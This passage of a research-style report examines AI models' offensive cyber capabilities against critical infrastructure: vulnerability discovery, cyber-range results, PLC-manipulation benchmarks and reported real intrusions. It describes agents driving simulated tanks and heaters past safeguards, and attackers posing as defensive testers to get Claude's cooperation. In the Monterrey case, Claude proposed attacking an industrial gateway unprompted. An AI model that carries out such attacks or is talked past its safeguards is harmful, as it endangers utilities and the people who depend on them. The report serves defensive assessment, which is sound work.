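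All of these programs have active maintainers who release fixes, so none is a legacy system. But equipment makers build free software such as OpenSSL into their products, and a fix to that software does not protect a device whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could search for vulnerabilities before attackers did. The company gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The launch partners are mostly technology companies, and none is a power or water company. In April, Carlini and colleagues estimated that they had more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones waiting for disclosure.

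One partner, Palo Alto Networks, makes firewalls, the kind of device attackers used to enter the Polish wind farms. After it began using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it found 75 vulnerabilities in its own products, more than seven times its usual monthly number, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026).

### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

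An attacker needs an exploit to make use of a flaw, and until recently AI models were bad at writing them. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, and the older models took control of none.

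It still failed at times. It found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but couldn't turn the error into a working exploit.

Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let them take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This informal result may be the most relevant one for the argument about scarce experts, but Carlini and colleagues don't report how often such requests failed.

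### NOVA's 14,090 findings

Palo Alto also ran the largest of these searches on other people's code. Its system, NOVA, combines several AI models with conventional security tools. Zou reports that in two months NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 85 matched flaws in public records, and most of those became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, which suggests that other people are searching the same code.

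Just 8% of the findings were of kinds that fuzzers are good at finding, such as memory errors. Most of the rest were logic errors, such as a missing check on who may open a file. The low share probably overstates how far AI has moved beyond fuzzing, because only 39 of the projects use C or C++, the languages in which memory errors are most common. Most of the others use Go or JavaScript, which largely prevent such errors. Operating systems and the software inside industrial devices are mostly written in C or C++, so bugs that fuzzers are good at finding would likely make up a larger share there.

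The total is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Seventeen PHP projects account for 2,740 findings, while 2,197 JavaScript and TypeScript projects average little more than one each. In 4,141 cases, NOVA found that an application could reach a flaw in another package it uses. If the total includes those cases, some flaws are counted several times. The share of findings rated high or critical is 29% on one version of the standard severity scale and 40% on a newer one. Palo Alto's summary uses the higher figure.

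In a trial on 14 projects described in Zou's report, different models found mostly different vulnerabilities. The model with the most findings confirmed 235, including 185 that no other model found. The model with the fewest confirmed 139, including 93 that no other model found. With so little overlap, there are probably many more flaws that none of the models has found. A defender who fixes every flaw that one model reports should expect an attacker with a different model to find others.

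### How many findings were false

Memory errors are the easiest findings to verify, because a standard tool detects them as they happen. Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

Other flaws need human judgement. Professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. That is a very good record, but the reports had already passed the model's own filter, and Anthropic sends the most severe ones to reviewers first, so the thousands of unchecked findings could be less reliable. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic published its account, so outsiders could examine very few. For some of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its documents, which will let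 it prove later that it had them at the time.

NOVA counts a finding only after it has triggered the flaw again in a clean copy of the software. Zou gives no rate of false findings. Palo Alto sells a service that shields customers from unpatched flaws, so it has a commercial interest in reporting many flaws.

These checks don't show how many flaws the models missed. Measuring that requires planting flaws and counting how many the models find, as DARPA, the US military's research agency, did in a contest that ended in August 2025. The seven finalist systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%), up from 37% in the previous year's round, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. Models have improved much since then, so the figure is best read as a lower limit on what such systems can find today.

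### Weak settings on a cloud platform

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used several of them to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week search, which was run on a copy of the platform that contained no real data. The engineers assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

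In the first of the three methods tested, a model only read the source code. This method took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems, but many of the problems were minor or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most staff time.

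In the second method an agent probed the running system by itself, and in the third a security researcher approved each step. Both methods found the same serious misconfiguration, which let an ordinary user access other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found all five steps for less than £150 in usage fees.

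A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials.

A modern cloud platform run by expert engineers has little in common with a pump station, and bad settings should, if anything, be harder to find there. Unlike spotting a factory password, finding a chain of five small mistakes used to require a specialist.

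### Planted backdoors

Backdoors are harder to test for, because the person who planted one wanted it to look normal. Buyers of industrial equipment also rarely get the source code. They usually have only the compiled program, which lacks most of the names and structure that make code readable.

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled programs. The team added backdoors to web servers and other network software, compiled the programs and gave them to AI agents along with standard analysis tools. In most tasks, the agent had to identify the function that contained the backdoor.

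The best model in February 2026, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. A skilled human could have spotted the backdoors fairly easily. In one task, Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran system commands, but dismissed it as a normal feature. It had not checked the source of the commands, which was a message any outsider could send.

Models also reported backdoors or other problems in 28% of the tests on clean programs. At these rates, a utility that checked 1,000 programs, one of which had a backdoor, would get about 280 false alarms and have an even chance of finding the backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

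Later results show fewer false alarms. In the ranking on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a version of GPT-5.2 found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. The ranking doesn't include Mythos Preview or the GPT-6 models, which would probably score much higher. Still, a search for suspicious commands would have missed the backdoor in Juniper's firewalls, which was a single changed constant.

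False alarms are also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A defender has to investigate every suspected flaw before trusting a device. An attacker who owns the same model can test the suspected flaws on it and needs only one to be real.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Attacking a company takes far more than exploiting one flaw. The intruder also has to explore the network, collect passwords, move from one computer to the next and keep track of what has worked. AISI tests AI on these tasks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

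The best-known test range is The Last Ones, a small corporate network with weak defences. An attack on it takes 32 steps and starts with the attacker already inside. Human experts would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the range, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during a run raised performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

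None of those seven models finished the range. Mythos Preview became the first to finish it, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also solved a second range, which imitates an industrial site. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

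Such a run costs much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. It cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Anyone can download the last two, both Chinese models, and run them without the developer's supervision. On The Last Ones, open models like these were about seven months behind the best closed ones.

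### How fast task length has grown

AISI also gives models shorter, self-contained tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It uses the success rates to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert work.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Task length grows a little under threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

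The most recent part of the trend is uncertain because the test is now too easy for the best models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of all tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. Leaving out any single model still keeps the earlier estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

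### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for the office, network management and research. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection against malware. AISI did not deliberately include a route to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

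In AISI's Zero Energy test, the models started on a separate machine that was connected to the network but had no password for it. They had to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research section. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models did so in every completed run.

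| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline, and cost about $50. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

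The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their score did. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

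The most important of AISI's several caveats is that the models skipped the first stage of a real attack, getting in from outside. A misconfigured router let their machine pass as one inside the network, so they could contact internal servers directly, though they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows what the models can do after a break-in. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks starting outside and inside the network separately.

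OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can try again after a refusal. The safeguards may also matter less with time. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match Astra's abilities during 2027, and nobody can force users of an open model to leave its safeguards on.

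Automatic malware protection was running, but no human or AI defenders watched the network or responded to alarms. The systems lacked the latest patches, and one Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

### From simulated to real networks

Many real networks are probably easier to attack than Zero Energy. AISI built all of it recently and carefully, so it had no legacy clutter, such as a forgotten, unpatched server or an account that a contractor stopped using years ago. Colonial Pipeline's attackers got in through an account of that kind. Haigh has said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British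 company networks by themselves. After the test, the NCSC advised organisations to replace or disconnect exposed systems that they can't patch or monitor.

The missing Windows protection matters less for legacy systems than for modern ones, because older versions of Windows don't have it. The router error can also count as evidence that the results apply to legacy systems. Specialists designed and reviewed the network for months and still left a weak configuration, which the models found and used. An ordinary company with fewer specialists and a much older network should expect more such errors.

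The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI believes the results understate what the models can do. Larger budgets, better tools around the model or human guidance could improve the results.

A company with a good security team would be harder to attack. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, and the models spent that time experimenting on protected services, which tends to set off alarms. Haigh stressed that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggest that stealth has improved much less than other skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all the simple network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. The model also failed against fully hardened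 targets.

That last result seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the level it reserves for models that can attack hardened real-world systems without human help. But when OpenAI first discussed the rating, it wrote only that it could not rule out that level, so the rating may partly reflect caution.

Real networks are also bigger than the simulation, and most now depend on cloud services for logins, which Zero Energy did not have. An agent could waste a lot of time in a network of 10,000 computers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, since models may soon solve every range without them. Until someone runs such tests, nobody can say how much a security team lowers the success rate.

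But a town's water utility has no team defending its network. If its only IT employee goes home at five, an agent that starts then could finish a 15-hour run before anyone looks at the logs. Nobody noticed the intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant for a week. A test network without defenders is therefore a fair model of the networks these operators run, and the more important question is whether an attacker can get inside.

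An attacker who controls a company's Windows computers still does not control its machinery, but the intrusion can be enough to stop the machinery, as happened at Colonial.

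## Tests of AI on industrial controllers and isolated networks

To make machinery do something harmful, an intruder has to overcome the controller's own program. The PLC may cancel a false command on its next cycle, as in the small-town water plant, or the command may change a value that the program never uses. Even a change to a value the program does use may not last. If an AI agent tries to make a tank overflow by raising the level at which the pump stops, the water rises, but a safeguard may then open a drain and lower it again.

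The few attacks that broke machinery or disabled its protection each required long study of a single plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that these attacks have been rare because few attackers have such knowledge. It adds that a model that can identify an industrial gateway on a network map and explain its importance now fills part of this gap. Identifying a gateway still takes much less knowledge than causing physical damage, such as making a tank overflow.

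### PLCBench

The most direct test of that second ability is PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026. They wired four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulated industrial processes. The controllers and their network traffic are real, but a computer model simulates the tanks and heaters, sending sensor readings to the PLC and reacting to its commands. The Siemens controller is an S7-300, the legacy type without encryption or authentication.

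Every agent started with a working network connection to the programmable logic controller (PLC), so the test does not cover breaking into the network. The agent had the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and public software for communicating with industrial equipment. It could also request readings from the process. Nobody told it which protocol the PLC used, which stored values controlled the pump or how the PLC's program worked. It had to find out by changing a value, reading it back and watching whether the process responded. Each run could last at most 100 actions or one hour.

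Zhou and colleagues first checked that each process stayed stable for an hour when left alone, and that a script written with full knowledge of the controller could reach the harmful goal. The goal was therefore achievable even in runs where the agents failed. They scored the runs from recordings of the network traffic and the process, and ignored what the agents claimed to have done.

Five models each attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs in total. In 75 runs (31%), the agent held the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

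| What the agent achieved | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed a value in the PLC | 141 |
| Changed a value that the running process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept the process in the harmful target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agent read no data in 98 runs, 96 of them on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. All 60 agents found the Beckhoff's control service, but only 12 read any data from it. Only 12 agents found the service on the Mitsubishi. Every agent read data from the S7-300 in every run.

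The two difficult controllers mostly used less familiar protocols and were harder to set up. Zhou and colleagues call this friction and warn against treating it as protection. They also ran the four processes on a software PLC that uses Modbus, a common protocol that has no authentication. There, all 60 agents changed a relevant value, and 30 reached the harmful state. Since each manufacturer's protocol appeared on only one real controller, the test can't separate the protocol's effect from the device's. But it suggests that owners of old Siemens and Modbus equipment shouldn't expect a model to get stuck at this stage.

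An agent that could read data could almost always change it, because the laboratory controllers allowed this. Another 62 runs failed after the agent had changed a value the process uses. In 22 of them, the process never stayed abnormal for five seconds. In the other 40 it did, but the agent could not hold it in the target state long enough. How often this happened varied by process.

| Simulated process | Harmful state to hold for 30 seconds | What made it difficult | Successes among runs that changed a relevant value |
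|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Forced recovery starts at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heater | Temperature above 130°C | Forced cooling starts above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | Recovery from a high level works against the goal | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | Third tank above 85%, fourth between 45% and 60% | Filling one tank disturbs the others | 11 of 33 |

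An agent that pushed the heater too hard triggered the cooling, and its 30-second count restarted if the temperature dropped below 130°C. The agents succeeded because the safeguards reacted only to extremes and allowed harmful states just short of them. In the heated tank, the safeguard acted on the water level but didn't adjust the heater. Zhou and colleagues recommend safeguards that also recognise dangerous combinations of conditions, and safety equipment that an intruder can't reprogram through the same connection.

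Success rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each succeeded in between 5 and 15. GPT-5.5 reached the harmful state at least once in all 16 combinations, but in all three attempts in only nine. It reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 5 of 23 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refusals counted as failures, so they may partly explain the lower scores.

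Once the best model had worked out how to communicate with the PLC, it had little difficulty controlling the process. This casts doubt on the idea that the need for engineering knowledge will keep protecting plants. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and a current one would probably do better.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, giving the agents extra readings from inside the process and its control loop. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). The agents were no better at finding or reading the PLC, so the extra readings seem to have helped them control the process. Operators have good reasons to collect such data, but an account that can view it shouldn't also have permission to change settings.

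Holding a tank at 85% for half a minute would not harm anyone, and a run counted as a success even if the process recovered afterwards. The test had no operators who might have stepped in and no real pumps to damage. However, the rules barred agents from stopping a controller or replacing its program, which attackers did in Poland and at some American sites in 2026. The agents therefore had to use a harder method than many real attackers do.

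### An exploit for a second controller

PLCBench agents sent commands that the controllers were built to accept. An exploit can give an attacker deeper control by running the attacker's own code on the PLC, which may be able to override safety logic. Forescout, a security company, tested whether AI could help it adapt a working exploit for one PLC made by WAGO to a similar WAGO model. The exploit was based on a vulnerability catalogued in 2021. Forescout had the second controller and a copy of its compiled software, but no source code and no way to watch the software run inside the device.

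The researchers first used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which confirmed the flaw and crashed the controller but got no further. It also pointed to what may be another, unknown vulnerability. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when unsure and showed it where in the software the flaw was. It still followed several false leads, and a researcher had to help it interpret parts of the compiled code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in usage fees. These figures exclude the earlier attempts and the researcher's time.

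Once its first harmless code was running on the controller, the model took 12 minutes to write two versions that sent messages over the network. Forescout then asked it to build a more capable program that an attacker could control remotely. One attempt wrote to the wrong part of memory and destroyed the controller.

Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the controller. For a small utility, an attack like this is a much smaller concern than a factory password that was never changed. But Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing Firefox exploits, so Forescout's experience may already be out of date.

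The destroyed controller would be a setback for a spy who wanted to stay hidden, but it might be enough for a saboteur, such as the attackers in Poland. An attacker can also buy a spare PLC and make the mistakes on that before attacking the real one.

### Ready-made tools

Some of the difficulty in these tests comes from handling industrial protocols, which a programmer can do for the model. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) measured how much this helps in digital substations. A substation changes the voltage of electricity and switches power lines on and off. In a digital substation, the devices that measure current and open breakers exchange messages over a network.

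The test has 81 tasks. In 30, a model reads a substation's configuration files, in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic, and in the remaining 21 it acts on a live simulated device, for example by opening a breaker. Keppler and colleagues ran five models with and without tools they had written for substation protocols. Without the tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 95.7% on the configuration files but 60.1% on the live tasks, where the tools raised its score to 98.1%. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, went from 25.5% to 82.4%.

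The models already knew substation terminology but mostly lacked practical skill with the protocols. For instance, they often tried to change values that a device only reports. Tools that handle the protocols have to be written only once, and a less capable model can then use them, so the low scores without tools offer little lasting reassurance. The high scores also need careful reading, because a live task counted as solved when the simulated device recorded the change. In PLCBench, the heater and tanks resisted the model's changes, but here no current flowed and nothing resisted them. Opening a breaker doesn't require overcoming such resistance, but keeping a grid in a dangerous state might.

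Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US also gave an AI model purpose-built tools, in this case to help defenders. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how they used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025 to recreate attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. Defenders recreate attacks to find weak points, then repeat them to check whether their fixes worked. The laboratory estimates that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known method.

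The saving is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how a model would perform alone, because experts chose the attacks and built the tools, and Anthropic gives no success rate. A utility with one IT employee would never have spent weeks on such an exercise, so it would benefit if the price falls far enough and someone can fix the weaknesses found.

### From the office network to the controls

Most real intruders start further from the PLC than the agents in PLCBench did. AISI's Cooling Tower range, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, covers part of that extra distance. In AISI's paper on its ranges, the best models of early 2026 completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

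Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower when AISI first tested it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the IT sections of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 got stuck at the same stage, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In PLCBench, where it had a connection to the PLC from the start, GPT-5.5 drove simulated tanks into harmful states in most of its runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

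No later result for Cooling Tower seems to be public. The two Astra models have since broken into Zero Energy, a much better protected company network, so the IT steps in Cooling Tower would probably be easier for them now. Cooling Tower had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy that sells cyber defence, ran a broader test with real equipment and published the results on 6 October 2026. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, several makes of PLC, a motor and a robotic arm, on a network with separate office and production zones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.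 In another, a model found the robotic arm, took over its administrator account and moved the arm.

The models had the ranges of network addresses to examine but no engineering documents. One of them tried to change what operators saw on their screens but first edited the wrong version of the display. It detected that the edit had no effect, found the version in use and changed that instead. It also found a server that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. It concluded that an attacker could use this server to send commands to the PLCs while showing operators false readings. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was only an inference and that no real operator was fooled.

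Firewalls and the separation between zones slowed the models, one PLC at first rejected a stop command, and a switch set to local control prevented a model from starting the motor. The models often found a way around such defences. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, exploiting the same weak configurations that attackers have used for years.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve every exploit and every physical action. Booz Allen used two unnamed models and chose both the objectives and the network, and nobody has repeated the test. The eight successes out of eight may therefore be due as much to the choice of objectives as to the models' ability. Moving an arm once is also easier than holding a process in a state that its controller counteracts. The speed of the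 attacks is harder to dismiss, and it matters because a firewall that delays an intruder by a few minutes does little for a plant whose staff review alarms the next morning.

### What an air gap takes away

Some of these tests ran on isolated networks, but they did not test an air gap, because the model had a connection to the PLCs that an attacker facing a true air gap would not have. Zhou and colleagues cut their PLCs off from the internet to keep the experiment from harming anyone else. But models such as GPT-5.5 run in their makers' data centres, so the test software had to pass each action from the model to the PLC and each reading back.

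An agent depends on that exchange because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. GPT-5.5's successful PLCBench runs took a median of 38 actions to reach the harmful state. If someone carried one action a day into the plant on a USB stick and brought back the result, 38 actions would take more than five weeks. The attacker could put many experiments on one stick, but a tank's reaction, which takes seconds, would still reach the model a day late. Better readings raised the success rate in PLCBench by about 20 percentage points, so delayed or missing readings would probably lower it, though nobody has measured by how much.

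The attacker can instead write a program in advance that needs no further instructions once inside, as Stuxnet's makers did without AI. A model could reduce the work of preparation by analyzing stolen plans and testing the attack on a controller of the same type. The program would then have to work in a plant the model had never seen. Many of the Forescout team's attempts failed even though they had the right controller to test on.

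### What can cross the gap

People carry information out of isolated plants as well as files into them. Help Net Security reports that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, believes industrial firms are asking public AI models for help with operational technology (OT) problems. An engineer who pastes a control program into a chatbot to find a mistake sends part of the plant's design outside the isolated network. It is unclear whether attackers could obtain such conversations, but they might get the same files from the engineer's office computer.

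Suppliers are a greater concern than USB sticks because plants allow suppliers' laptops and software updates across the air gap. One compromised update can also reach many plants, while a USB stick usually reaches one. NotPetya, for example, spread through updates to a Ukrainian tax program. If AI helps attackers break into the companies that write control software, it could weaken air gaps even if no AI agent operates inside an isolated network.

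An attacker might also run an open model such as Qwen3.5 inside the isolated network. The model needs no internet connection, so it could again get the results of its actions quickly. But the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 needs about 200 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, and a ten-year-old control-room PC might have eight. Someone would have to carry in a powerful computer and connect it, and an attacker with that kind of inside help has less need for AI.

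Models small enough for an old PC are much weaker. The smallest model in CritBench, GPT-5 nano, solved 39.9% of the live tasks without special tools and 57.2% with them. It is not an open model, but its scores give a rough idea of what a small open model could do. To equip a model with the right tools, the attacker would have to know in advance which protocols the plant uses.

Even large open models may be poor at planning such attacks. The security company Frenos had ten models plan attacks on simulated water and power systems from information it supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. The best open model from outside the US did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open model in 5.2%. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed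 access the attacker didn't have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, relaying an Axios report, gives the top three "full" success rates of only 17.9% to 31.9%, presumably by a stricter standard.

Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check the gap it reported. The Decoder reported a smaller gap from AISI's tests on The Last Ones. Open models will improve, and researchers keep finding ways to make small ones more capable, but the memory of a PLC or an old control-room computer will stay the same until somebody replaces the hardware.

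Almost no direct experiments have tested whether air gaps protect against AI. No one seems to have published a test in which an AI agent attacked industrial equipment from inside a network with no outside connection, or in which testers sent in a program that a model had prepared without seeing the plant. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap for a laboratory that already owns the controllers. Until someone runs one, the argument that air gaps protect against AI rests on how agents work and on past attacks by people.

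The argument that isolation protects against AI-assisted attacks is fairly strong for a true air gap. Someone still has to bring a USB stick, a laptop or an update into each plant, and AI does not make that much cheaper. Attackers would again have to choose their targets carefully, which used to protect small utilities. But if a forgotten connection links the plant to the office network, an AI agent on a billing office computer could search for it all night for a few dollars.

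## Reports of real attacks in which AI was used

The best-documented known attack on infrastructure that involved AI was against a Mexican water utility. In January 2026 an intruder in the utility's office network told an AI model to explore it. The model found a possible way into the control systems, although nobody had asked it to look for one.

### Monterrey

The utility provides water and drainage for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The same intruder attacked several other Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to help analyse the part that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI models had written. These items are unusually direct evidence of what the AI did, because investigators usually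 have to reconstruct an attack from the victim's logs.

The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, all of which used publicly known methods. Claude also turned a basic program for controlling hacked computers into a professional one within two days. Dragos thinks AI cut the time needed to build the tools from days or weeks to hours.

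While exploring the office network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the control systems and office computers. Claude recognised the gateway's purpose and recommended it as a priority target because of its connection to critical infrastructure. A single password protected the login page. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guessing. Every attempt failed, and the intruder turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the control systems.

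Claude identified something that the intruder, who showed no real knowledge of OT, might have missed. An experienced attacker would probably have found it too, though Dragos expects that a manual search would have taken considerably longer. The attack failed because the password wasn't on the lists, as was also the case with a few of the control-room computers in Poland.

Nobody has identified the intruder, who consistently used Spanish. The attack took place three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its failure is weak evidence of what an intruder with a current model could do.

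### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were looking up exposed Siemens controllers on internet scanning services and using AI to write scripts that target them. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program, and they look like ordinary monitoring software. They rely on a freely available software library, published vulnerabilities, and default or weak passwords.

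The agencies think the attackers are mostly exploring and testing, to prepare for disruption later. They name no attacker or victim and report no physical effect. They don't explain how they know that AI generated the scripts.

AI could plausibly have written the scripts. Every agent in PLCBench managed to read data from a Siemens S7-300, which is on the agencies' list of targets along with much newer models and some safety controllers. But a competent programmer using the free library could probably write a basic version of such a script too, so the scripts don't show whether the attackers were beginners or experts saving time.

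The agencies recommend patching, using passwords, monitoring, and taking the controllers off the internet. Taking them off the internet matters most for owners of an S7-300, which has no authentication.

### The campaign of November 2025 and its successors

Most of the other evidence comes from attacks on ordinary companies and government offices. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group from using Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and it carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords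 that did not work.

Anthropic could read the attackers' exchanges with its model, which are good evidence of who did what. Outsiders could not check this evidence because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that investigators normally share. Anthropic later compared attackers and found that this group stood out more for its scaffolding than for the number of techniques it used. The scaffolding was the software around the model that let the model move from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a person.

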